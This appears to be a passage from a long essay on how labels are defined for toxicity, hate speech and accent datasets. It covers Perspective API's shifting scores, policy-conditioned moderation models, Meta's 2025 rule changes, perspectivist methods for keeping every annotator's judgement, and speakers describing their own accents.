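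The scores also depended on decisions that the definition didn't mention. Whether a comment will drive people away depends on the discussion, but Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the surrounding conversation. It returned a number between 0 and 1, and researchers had to choose a cutoff for toxicity. Some chose 0.5 and others 0.7, so a comment that scored 0.6 would be labelled toxic in one paper and non-toxic in another. The score didn't represent the share of annotators who found a comment toxic, or how severe it was, so researchers had little basis for choosing a cutoff.

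Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets from the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. That score would result, for example, if Perspective found a third of the uncivil tweets and two thirds of the tweets it flagged were civil. The toxicity score was therefore a poor substitute for a measure of incivility. Perspective may still have detected toxicity well, since a politician can be uncivil without being rude in Jigsaw's sense.

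Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Perspective had scored the openings by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues resubmitted them in February 2023, the number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. These counts give a net reduction of 46%, but the paper's text gives 49%, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat.

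Jigsaw's published definition had stayed essentially the same. The new scores may well have been better, since the early version was known for flagging harmless sentences that mentioned a minority group, and slurs change over time. But nobody outside Jigsaw could tell how much of the drop came from corrected mistakes and how much from a higher bar for toxicity.

The retraining also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the text from each of its 37 models when that model was added, so different versions of Perspective had scored different models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the results changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th to 23rd place.

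Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that it will not help users move to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study what it did. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, without which researchers will be unable to score new text the same way or establish why old text received its scores.

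### Classifiers that take the policy as input

Perspective was trained on examples labelled for toxicity. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier of this kind is not given the written policy. It has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier, usually on new labels.

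OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, takes a policy and the text to classify. It works through how the policy applies, then gives a decision and its reasoning. The moderators of a video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, try it on some examples, and edit it if they disliked the results. This suits the view that a definition should settle the label, because the classifier takes the definition as input and nobody has to label thousands of comments first.

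OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for both sizes of the model. In the hardest test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model matched the gold label under every one. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%, while the general-purpose models that OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from scored about 32%. Even a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. On two more conventional moderation tests, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 was between 0.79 and 0.83.

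OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that it is too slow and expensive to run on everything posted to a large platform. Speed is now less of an obstacle. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a much smaller model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it breaks a given rule. The model scored an F1 of 0.913 on a test with fine-grained categories. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, present an even smaller model that scores a text on several categories of a policy in one pass and is fast enough for live chat.

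These models still need someone to settle the questions that a policy leaves open. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral on the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky by asking ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm. If several answers were yes, the researchers kept the label with the highest score, a tie-breaking rule of the kind that the procurement experts had failed to write.

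Training also introduces human readings of the policy. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, and people normally provide the gold labels in such tests too. If two experts read a rule differently, the model can agree with only one of them. A moderator can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a decision, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied, so it is weak evidence that the model followed the rule.

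Hartmann and colleagues object that such models just move the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people keep track of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of its models. Two papers could both report "toxicity" using the same classifier with different policies. This seems much easier to fix than Perspective's problems were, since a researcher can publish a page of text with the results. Developers may also copy policies rather than write their own, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made ones for gpt-oss-safeguard. If many developers adopt these unchanged, they will again be relying on one company's definitions, although this time they will be able to read them in full.

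### When the definition changes

On January 7, 2025, Meta revised its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed them *Hateful Conduct*. The published policy shows which text Meta deleted and added. Some posts that broke the old rules were allowed under the new ones.

| Post | Before January 7 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Calls members of a religion mentally ill | Prohibited | Prohibited |
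| Claims that a protected group doesn't exist | Prohibited | Meta deleted the rule |
| Calls for keeping transgender women out of women's bathrooms | Allowed only if a specialist team approved it | Allowed |

Meta justifies the first change by pointing to political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender issues, and to the casual use of words like "weird".

The revision also applied to old posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, notes in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) that Meta applies updated rules to everything on its platforms. A moderator who correctly labelled a post as a violation in 2023 would therefore have had to label the same post as acceptable in 2025.

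*Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a collection of 50,000 posts in which a policy change altered the labels of 10,000. A classifier trained on the old labels would continue to enforce the old policy. The paper proposes a system that resembles case law. It keeps a library of labelled posts, finds the ones most similar to a new post, and labels the new post by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library without changing the model.

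None of this refutes the view, since a legislature can also change the age of adulthood. But a label is correct only under a particular dated version of a rule, so anyone who reuses Meta's labels needs to know which version the moderators applied. This dependence on the rule also limits what we can infer from the label. People who opposed the revision don't believe that calling gay people mentally ill stopped being hateful on January 7, and many who supported it would say that some of the newly permitted posts had never been hateful.

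### Borderline cases and who decides

The Oversight Board had to apply both versions of the rules to the same two posts. One was a video of a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom. The other showed a transgender girl winning a girls' race. The captions described the transgender woman as a male student and the transgender girl as a boy "who thinks he's a girl". The Board's members all agreed that neither post broke the new rules, but they disagreed about whether the posts broke the old ones.

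Part of the dispute was about the rule against denying that a protected group exists. Meta argued that denying somebody belongs to a group is different from denying that the group exists, and the majority also found no violation. A minority thought the posts broke this rule and also amounted to calls for exclusion. Unlike crowd workers with a few seconds per item, the members had several months, Meta's answers to their questions and the company's internal guidance, but they still disagreed about what a sentence in the rules meant.

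Meta could have added a rule on whether describing a transgender woman as male counts as denying that transgender people exist. That would have settled one question, but later posts would have raised others that the new rule didn't cover. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only approach completeness, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Longer guidelines cover more cases, but annotators need more training and more time per item to apply them, and may overlook the relevant line.

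Revising a definition can also introduce new ambiguities. Meta still lists "expressions of contempt or disgust" among the things it removes in the introduction to its current rules. But it has deleted "I despise" and "I hate" from the detailed list of examples, keeping only expressions suggesting that the target makes people sick. An annotator labeling "I despise Catholics" could reasonably follow either passage. The public text does not resolve this, though Meta's internal guidance may.

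A more basic objection concerns who writes the definition. Röttger and colleagues warn that writing it without marginalised people can disregard the beliefs of minorities. On a commercial platform, the company decides what the definition says, and its users and annotators may have no say. A majority vote among annotators at least reflects the views of some group, even if that group is self-selected.

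Röttger and colleagues answer that people can review, challenge and disagree with a written rule. The cases above give this some support. Hartmann and colleagues could read both Jigsaw's definition and its annotation scheme, so they could point out that the two didn't match. They could not explain why Perspective rated some dialects as more toxic than others, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were. Before January 2025, Meta's exceptions for bathrooms and sports existed only in its internal guidance, so moderators were applying a rule that users had never seen. The Board thought that publishing the exceptions made the rules more transparent, though it was concerned about how the revision might affect gay and transgender people.

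The Board also asked Meta to stop using the word "transgenderism" in its rules, arguing that rules should be neutrally worded. In a June 2025 update to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), the company replied that it would consider other terms, but that being clear may sometimes mean using language that some people find offensive. The Board could object to a specific word and get a public answer, which would hardly have been possible if the labels had come from a vote. But it could not make Meta change the word, which is still in the rules.

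## The view that every annotator's judgement should be kept

Perspectivists would rather keep the judgement of everyone who labelled an item than leave the decision to whoever writes the definition. If four out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, perspectivists want the dataset to keep all ten answers, because they regard the spread of judgements as the fact worth recording for a category like toxicity.

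This argument applies well to toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and different comments drive different people away. The most accurate description of a comment may be that it would drive away 40% of its readers. A dataset maker who shortens this to "not toxic" discards information about the readers without describing the comment any more accurately.

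*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 always object to a certain phrase and annotators 3, 4 and 5 never do. If 1, 2 and 3 label one comment containing the phrase and 3, 4 and 5 label another, the majority calls the first comment offensive and the second harmless. A model trained on the majority labels has to treat this variation as random, although each annotator followed a simple rule that the model could have learned.

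### From crowd truth to perspectivism

An early statement of the view came from research on medical text. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers how a sentence related two highlighted terms. One sentence said that gadolinium agents, used for patients with severe kidney failure, "show signs of" the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both answers seem reasonable, and most experts could not tell the two relations apart in a sentence either. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it can reveal a vague sentence or overlapping categories.

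Aroyo and Welty turn the workers' votes into a clarity score for each sentence. The score is the number of votes for the most popular answer, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all answers. In their data, all 13 workers chose "symptom" for one sentence, which gives 13/13 = 1. For another, four chose "cause", three "associated with" and four "other", which gives 4/√(16 + 9 + 16) ≈ 0.62. They give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing because they argue that a program shouldn't be penalised heavily for missing an answer that people can't agree on.

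They also reject writing longer guidelines, which in their experience removes disagreement without improving the labels. One project's guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, annotators must label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, though on one clear reading she has left it. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with each other, but some will give an answer they don't believe.

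Experts were not much better than the crowd. Medical experts often reported a relation that the sentence didn't state, because they knew it to be true. The crowd read more literally, which made its labels more useful for training a program to read.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their examples don't support that. Even if a sentence leaves open how two things are related, a vote among its readers has no bearing on whether gadolinium agents cause the disease. The case for keeping annotators' judgements doesn't depend on truth being relative, and later writers have mostly made narrower claims.

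*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be correct. "Variation" covers only plausible answers, so a slip of attention still counts as an error.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile in 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many judgements but may still reduce them to one label. By this definition, anyone who weights votes by reliability, as Dawid and Skene did, is already a weak perspectivist. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgements while training and testing the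 model, and Khurana and colleagues add that the model's output should also represent several perspectives. The first view therefore conflicts mainly with strong perspectivism.

Basile and colleagues place categories on a spectrum from objective to subjective and treat both ends as idealisations. They use agreement between annotators as a guide to where a category belongs, but agreement is an unreliable guide. In a study they cite, pathologists grading ovarian tumours reached a kappa of only 0.25, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the danger of a tumour is subjective. A perspectivist therefore needs a reason other than low agreement to think that a category is subjective.

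This view has spread quickly among people who study annotation. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) titled their paper on it *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

### What each method keeps

The simplest step is to publish disaggregated labels, meaning every label each annotator submitted. Anyone who dislikes the majority's answer can then combine the votes differently. Plank urges dataset makers to do this even if they can only do it for part of a dataset, and to include details such as how long each answer took and an anonymous ID for each annotator. Without these IDs, a researcher can see that four out of ten people called each of two comments toxic, but not whether they were the same four.

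A soft label keeps the proportions and drops the identities. To train a model on soft labels, the developer needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If q is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic and p is the probability that the model gives to "toxic", then:

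loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If four of ten annotators said "toxic", q is 0.4 for the soft label and 0 for the majority label, which is "not toxic".

| Model's prediction (p) | Loss on the soft label | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.10 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

With the soft label, the slope of the loss is −0.4/p + 0.6/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.4, so the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the vote. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 0. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the model towards a confident prediction for a comment that annotators disagreed about.

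The push is weaker when the model sees many similar comments, because the majority label will vary between them. If five people label each comment and each has a 40% chance of saying "toxic", the majority label will be "toxic" for 32% of the comments (the same calculation as for the dialect insult). A model that can't tell the comments apart will then predict "toxic" with a probability near 0.32. With 15 people per comment, the figure drops to 21%, even further from 40%, so hiring more annotators makes the majority label a worse record of how people are divided.

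Developers can train on the proportions without a new loss function. Basile and colleagues mention copying each comment once for every vote, which here means four copies labelled toxic and six labelled not toxic. The total loss is ten times the soft-label loss, so the same prediction minimises both.

Soft labels need many votes. If four of ten annotators choose a label, the 95% confidence interval for its share in the wider population runs from about 17% to 69%. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers stabilised only at about 15 workers per sentence, though their workers had more than a dozen answers to choose from.

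Davani and colleagues go further and keep track of who gave each answer. Their model first passes a comment through a language model, which turns it into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a separate final layer, called a head, which uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. The loss adds up the errors of all the heads:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy from before, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer to comment i (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic), and pᵢⱼ is the prediction from j's head. The second sum includes only the annotators who labelled comment i, so missing answers add nothing. Training on each answer updates both the annotator's own head and the shared language model, so each head benefits from comments its annotator never saw.

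Davani and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hateful or not, usually three to a post. The model has a separate output, called a head, for each annotator, so it predicts how all eighteen would label every post. A third of the people who read "Agreed. Traitors deserve to be shot. PERIOD." had called it hateful, and 7 of the 18 heads predicted that label. These predictions are only guesses about people, and everyone who read "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 8 of the heads predicted that label.

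The extra heads added less than two minutes to a training run of about twenty. But each head needs enough labels from its annotator to learn from. When Davani and colleagues used Reddit posts labelled for emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels for training. Some annotators had never answered yes for certain emotions, so their heads had no positive examples of those emotions to learn from.

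When there are thousands of annotators and most label few comments, developers usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each annotator, and people who answer alike tend to get similar numbers. One network then takes the numbers for the comment and the annotator and predicts the annotator's answer. As Xu and Jurgens set out, the loss is the same double sum as for heads, but pᵢⱼ now comes from a network that all the annotators share. The model can therefore use similar people's labels to help predict the answers of someone who has labelled only twenty comments. It may also make an unusual annotator look more typical than they are.

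Some of these models add a second term to the loss, λ Σᵢ D(qᵢ, p̄ᵢ), where D measures the distance between qᵢ, the observed spread of answers to comment i, and p̄ᵢ, the predicted spread. The developer chooses λ, and a higher value puts more weight on matching the overall spread relative to predicting each annotator's answer.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose a compromise between taking one majority vote across all annotators and training one model per annotator. They group annotators by how often they agree, take a majority vote within each group, and train the model to predict each group's answer. For example, they formed three groups from eleven people who had labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin. Unlike NUTMEG, the method needs no information about annotators' age or gender, but an annotator who disagrees with most of their group is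 still outvoted.

### Weighting the groups

Anyone who keeps all the judgements must still decide how much each should count. Suppose ten people label a comment, eight from group A and two from group B. One person in group A and both people in group B call it toxic.

| | Annotators | Say "toxic" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Group B | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Everyone, one vote each | 10 | 3 | 30% |
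| Groups weighted equally | | | 56% |

The last figure is (12.5% + 100%)/2, or 56.25%. It gives each member of group B four times the weight of each member of group A. If the cutoff is 50%, the comment is labelled harmless when each person counts equally and toxic when each group counts equally. The label changes to toxic once group B has more than about 43% of the total weight.

The right weighting depends on what the developer should be trying to find out, which the annotators' answers can't determine. If group B makes up a fifth of a forum's users and the developer wants to know how many users would object, 30% is the better estimate. If the comment is an insult aimed at group B, the developer may have a reason to give its members more weight than their share of users.

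Two people's votes are also very little evidence of what a group thinks. If only 30% of group B would call the comment toxic, two members picked at random would both do so 9% of the time. The true equally weighted figure would then be about 21%, not 56%, assuming the figure for group A is right. When both members vote "toxic", the 95% confidence interval for the group's true share runs from about 16% to 100%. Giving a small group more weight also magnifies the effect of chance in who was sampled.

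### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets the user decide how to weight annotators' judgements. They argue that a prediction such as "40% of annotators will say this comment is toxic" is hard to act on because the developer doesn't know who those people are or why they object.

Their system uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The 17,280 annotators also gave their gender, race, politics and other details. The model learns numbers for each comment, each annotator and each group that annotators belong to. The group numbers help with people who rated few comments, and the annotator's own numbers let the prediction for that person differ from the group's. The individual numbers may well improve predictions more than the group numbers do, since, as *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026)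 notes, models that use such personal details often gain more from learning individual habits than from demographic patterns. Because the ratings are on a scale, the loss is the average squared error, (rating − prediction)².

To classify a new comment, the system works as follows:

1. The user describes who should sit in each of twelve seats, for instance six conservatives and six liberals.
2. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment.
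3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the descriptions, and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the tests) and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The jury only loosely resembles one in court, because the jurors neither read the comment nor discuss it with each other. Repeating the draw makes the verdict depend less on which individuals are chosen, and the share of juries that reach a different result measures how much it still depends on them. The user can also change the jury's makeup by topic, for example by adding women for comments about women.

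The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 from group A and 2.0 from group B, and a comment counts as toxic above 1. A jury with nine members from A and three from B averages (9 × 0.6 + 3 × 2.0)/12 = 0.95, so the comment does not count as toxic. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to 1.07 and reverses the verdict. Someone who objects to the verdict can see that it depended on a single seat.

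Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier on about 14% of comments. It's unclear how much of this difference came from the choice of jurors, because the ordinary classifier was also a different kind of model.

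### Objections

A moderator must eventually either remove a comment or keep it, so critics may ask what is gained by delaying the decision. Davani and colleagues answer that combining the votes at the end, rather than at the beginning, lets the developer see which decisions are close. They measure how close a decision is by multiplying the share of heads that predict "hateful" by the share that don't. An even split among 18 heads gives 0.25, the maximum, while a 17–1 split gives about 0.05. A platform could send posts with high scores to a human moderator.

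The same disaggregated labels can also serve several purposes. A forum for children might remove comments that at least 20% of readers would find toxic, while a forum for political argument might set the threshold at 70%. Majority labels wouldn't be enough for either, because they don't show the percentage.

This reply works for the labels, but it leaves the moderator without a reason to give the person whose comment is removed. Under jury learning, the moderator can only describe the jury, not point to a rule as they could under a written policy. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms might use juries to avoid taking a position and to escape blame. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. A published jury is in effect a written rule about whose opinions count, and the platform still has to defend it.

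Another objection is that annotators are rarely a representative sample of any population. Fleisig and colleagues point out that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work platform, are younger and more often white than the US population. Platforms often don't limit how many items one person may label, so a dataset can mostly reflect the judgements of its busiest annotators. If the pool is unrepresentative, "40% of annotators" doesn't mean 40% of readers, and a soft label looks precise but describes only the people who annotated.

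Perspectivists can fairly reply that a majority vote has the same flaw and hides it. With disaggregated labels and some background information about the annotators, a researcher can at least reweight the answers to match a population. But reweighting can't make up for people missing from the annotator pool, and older people who do crowd work may not share the views of other older people.

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people, which is expensive. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per item for yes-or-no questions. Going from five annotators per comment to 12 would have raised the number of ratings for the comments Gordon and colleagues used from about 540,000 to 1.3 million. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) warns that such costs favour well-funded researchers, and that the more a dataset reveals about its annotators, the greater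 the risk to their privacy. Members of small groups bear more of this risk because they are easier to identify, and they may also have to do more of the labelling.

Perhaps the hardest practical problem is that keeping every judgement keeps the mistakes too. In experiments by Abercrombie and by Weber-Genzel and their colleagues, annotators often changed or rejected their own answers when they looked at them again. A soft label of 40% could come from four of ten annotators who held a firm opinion or from four who misread the comment.

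Aroyo and Welty do remove some workers, namely those who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't agree much with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalised for getting a bad batch. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. Their method protects minority views better than removing everyone who is often outvoted, because two dissenters who agree with each other can both stay. But it would still remove a careful worker whose view nobody else in the pool shares.

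Fleisig and colleagues argue that an annotator far from the average is "biased" only in the statistical sense. If that person belongs to the community under discussion and understands the context better, the average may reflect other annotators' prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues prefer checks that don't depend on agreement, such as how long people take and whether they get obvious cases right. These checks can catch inattentive annotators, but they can't show whether a careful person's answer to a difficult comment was a slip or an opinion. Basile and colleagues list separating slips from opinions as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all.

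Bad instructions cause similar trouble. Rair and colleagues object that methods for learning from disagreement usually take the categories as given. If a criterion is as unclear as the procurement experts' "mandatory requirement", a model with a head for each annotator would learn several readings of a badly written question, and a perspectivist might mistake those readings for points of view. Asking annotators to explain a sample of their answers would probably expose many such cases before anyone trained a model.

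The last objection is moral. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, complain that treating hate speech as subjective "affords equal validity to all positions" on matters such as sexism and racism. They distinguish hate from offence, and accept each person's answer about offence because only that person can know how offended they are. In their view, sexism and racism rest on shared cultural stereotypes that researchers can catalogue. So the question of whether a statement contains such a stereotype has a right answer, at least for a given culture and time, and an annotator can get it wrong. Annotators may miss a stereotype that sounds like a compliment, such as "women need to be protected", or refuse to call a statement sexist because they agree with it.

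A perspectivist can reply that recording an opinion doesn't endorse it. A developer who keeps every annotator's label can still give some annotators no weight, but one who keeps only the majority label can't recover the minority's judgements. Cercas Curry and colleagues have reason to want the separate labels, since they think a minority with experience of misogyny should sometimes prevail over a majority without it. But someone then has to decide whose judgements count, and can't do so from the judgements alone. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

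Cercas Curry and colleagues would use experience to decide whose judgement counts. They recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience or letting annotators say when they lack it, but admit that finding the right people for every case is probably impossible. It is also unclear what to do when people with the same experience disagree. Some women would call "women need to be protected" sexist and others would call it true. A developer who sides with the first group relies on a definition of sexism that the second group rejects.

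## The view that the person described should choose the label

When a label describes a person, such as "woman" or "Scottish accent", the dataset maker can ask that person instead of finding annotators with relevant experience. On the fourth view, annotators have no right to choose such labels, however many of them agree. If five annotators think a speaker sounds Irish but she calls her accent Glaswegian, the dataset maker should record "Glaswegian".

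One argument for this view is that people know more about themselves than an annotator does. An annotator has only a photograph or a few seconds of speech, while the speaker knows where she grew up, which languages she spoke at home and where she has lived since. The argument is even stronger for gender if, as Quaresmini and Zanotti hold, gender is a matter of self-identification, because a stranger then has little evidence except what the person tells them. People who define "man" and "woman" by sex reject that premise, but they can agree that adults usually know their own sex better than someone looking at a photograph does.

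The other argument is about autonomy and would apply even if annotators guessed well. Labels affect how others treat people, so people have a claim to decide how others describe them. In conversation, someone who hears the wrong pronoun can correct the speaker, but gender classifiers rarely allow this. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite research linking misgendering to worse mental health among transgender people. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, similarly favour self-described accents because they give speakers more say over the labels attached to their recordings.

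The knowledge and autonomy arguments have different implications when somebody is plainly mistaken. If a man who has always lived in Texas says he has no accent, the knowledge argument gives a dataset maker no reason to keep his answer. The autonomy argument gives some reason, though perhaps only a reason not to publish a label he would reject.

Neither argument applies to toxicity. The author of a comment knows what they meant, which could settle whether "I will take this bitch out" is about a dog. But whether a comment will drive people out of a discussion depends on its readers, and the author has no special knowledge of them. The author also has a motive to call the comment harmless. As for autonomy, the label describes a comment, not a person, and the people who have to read the comment have at least as good a claim to be heard as its author. The targets of an insult can't settle the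 label either, because they may disagree with each other. So someone can think people should choose their own gender label and still hold any of the other views about toxicity.

### Accents in the speaker's own words

Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that Mozilla started in 2017, lets speakers describe themselves. They can state their age, gender and accent or leave those fields blank (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. The English part now has about 2.6 million clips from 99,724 speakers (Mozilla, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, 2026).

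At first, Common Voice speakers had to pick their accent from a fixed list, and could add to it only by submitting a request through GitHub, a site for sharing code. Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* reports that some contributors felt marginalised by the accent tags. Mozilla therefore let speakers describe their accents in their own words and enter as many as they liked, while keeping the old list available. The Foundation announced the change for December 2021, but Reid and Williams date the release to mid-2022. Mozilla's instructions explained that accent is the way you pronounce words, and that the places you have lived and the languages you speak can influence it. Speakers could also add anything else they thought relevant.

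Reid and Williams studied the English recordings in version 11, which had 14,822 accent entries. They merged different wordings of the same description (about ten for "Midwestern United States"), which left 164 distinct accents. Sixteen came from the old list, and speakers had written the other 148 themselves.

| Type of description | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic | 112 | Midwestern United States, European, London |
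| First or other language | 13 | non-native speaker |
| Register (speech suited to a social situation) | 12 | academic, educated |
| Strength | 10 | mild, little bit |
| Voice quality | 7 | sultry, sassy |
| Named accent | 6 | Kiwi |
| Particular sounds | 5 | heavy consonants |
| Mixed or variable | 4 | mix of accents |
| Other | 2 | uncertainty, a physical change |

The numbers add up to 171 because seven accents fit two types. "Kiwi", for instance, names both an accent and a country. The 112 geographic descriptions make up 68% of the 164 accents. All sixteen options on the old list were geographic, so among the accents that speakers wrote themselves, the share is 65% (96 of 148).

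Some speakers put several kinds of information in one entry. Reid and Williams split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into three parts: "Indian", which is geographic; "Received Pronunciation", the prestige accent of England, which they classed as both a named accent and a register; and "tinge", which marks strength. They linked the parts to show that they occurred together, but the links have no direction, so "RP with a tinge of an Indian accent" would have produced the same parts and links, although it describes a different voice.

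These figures count descriptions, not speakers. The most common self-written accent that Reid and Williams mention is "Midwestern United States", with 17 speakers, and many others had only one. Most of the 14,822 entries therefore probably came from the old list. Reid and Williams acknowledge that the list may have influenced people who wrote their own descriptions, and that nobody checks whether the descriptions are accurate.

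The labels speakers choose may not even describe pronunciation. One speaker wrote "Sydney", although Reid and Williams understand that people there generally don't sound different from other Australians. Others wrote "European" or "Slavic" without naming a country, and Reid and Williams speculate that some of them didn't want to identify with a nation. Under the autonomy argument, a speaker is entitled to do that, but a developer learns little from the label about how the person sounds.

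The published version of the study, which Reid announced on Mozilla's forum, uses version 13 and repeats the analysis for Swahili. It concludes that the categories work in another language, a question the earlier version had left open. Its main finding is still that speakers mostly describe their accents by place but use a wider range of descriptions than dataset makers do.

### A linguist edits the descriptions

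Free-text labels are hard to use in an audit. If only one speaker in a dataset calls her accent "sultry", a high error rate on her speech could come from her accent, her microphone or the sentences she read. Researchers have to put speakers into larger groups, so someone other than the speaker decides who belongs together.

In *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) let speakers describe their own accents. They collected almost 40 hours of video calls between friends and acquaintances, paying each person £10 for every 15 minutes. Participants also answered questions about their first languages, when they began learning English, which languages they used at work and at home, and where they had lived for more than three years. They reported more than 40 accents and 51 first languages.

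A trained linguist then standardised the accent descriptions. "Scottish (Fife)" became "Scottish English", which loses some detail, and "American accent" became "US English", which changes little. Some people had written "fluent", which describes how well someone speaks rather than how they pronounce words. For these people, the linguist chose a local accent as the label, based on the language background and places they had lived that they had reported.

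Sanabria and colleagues say that the labels are "not definitive", because differences between accents are contested and involve identity as well as sound. They think it is impossible to match each speaker to one clearly defined accent, especially since many participants had lived in several places. The public version of the dataset keeps the speakers' original words, so other researchers can group them differently. Perspectivists recommend publishing each annotator's label for much the same reason.

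Grouping the speakers did produce useful results. Sanabria and colleagues measured word error rate, the number of substituted, omitted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had an error rate of 19.7% on the conversations, compared with 2.7% on a standard test of clear US English. Much of that gap may be because people speak differently when chatting than when reading aloud. But within the Edinburgh recordings, all the systems did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. The researchers could not have reported this without some kind of accent label.

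Fixed labels wouldn't necessarily make datasets easier to compare. Reid and Williams looked at twelve openly available speech datasets and found that none used a standard system for accents and five recorded no accents at all. *Right the Docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023), which draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and the documentation of nine datasets, concludes that practitioners can't readily compare what is in them. A standard code can also be too broad to help. For example, the code for Australian English, en-AU, covers every Australian, including recent migrants.

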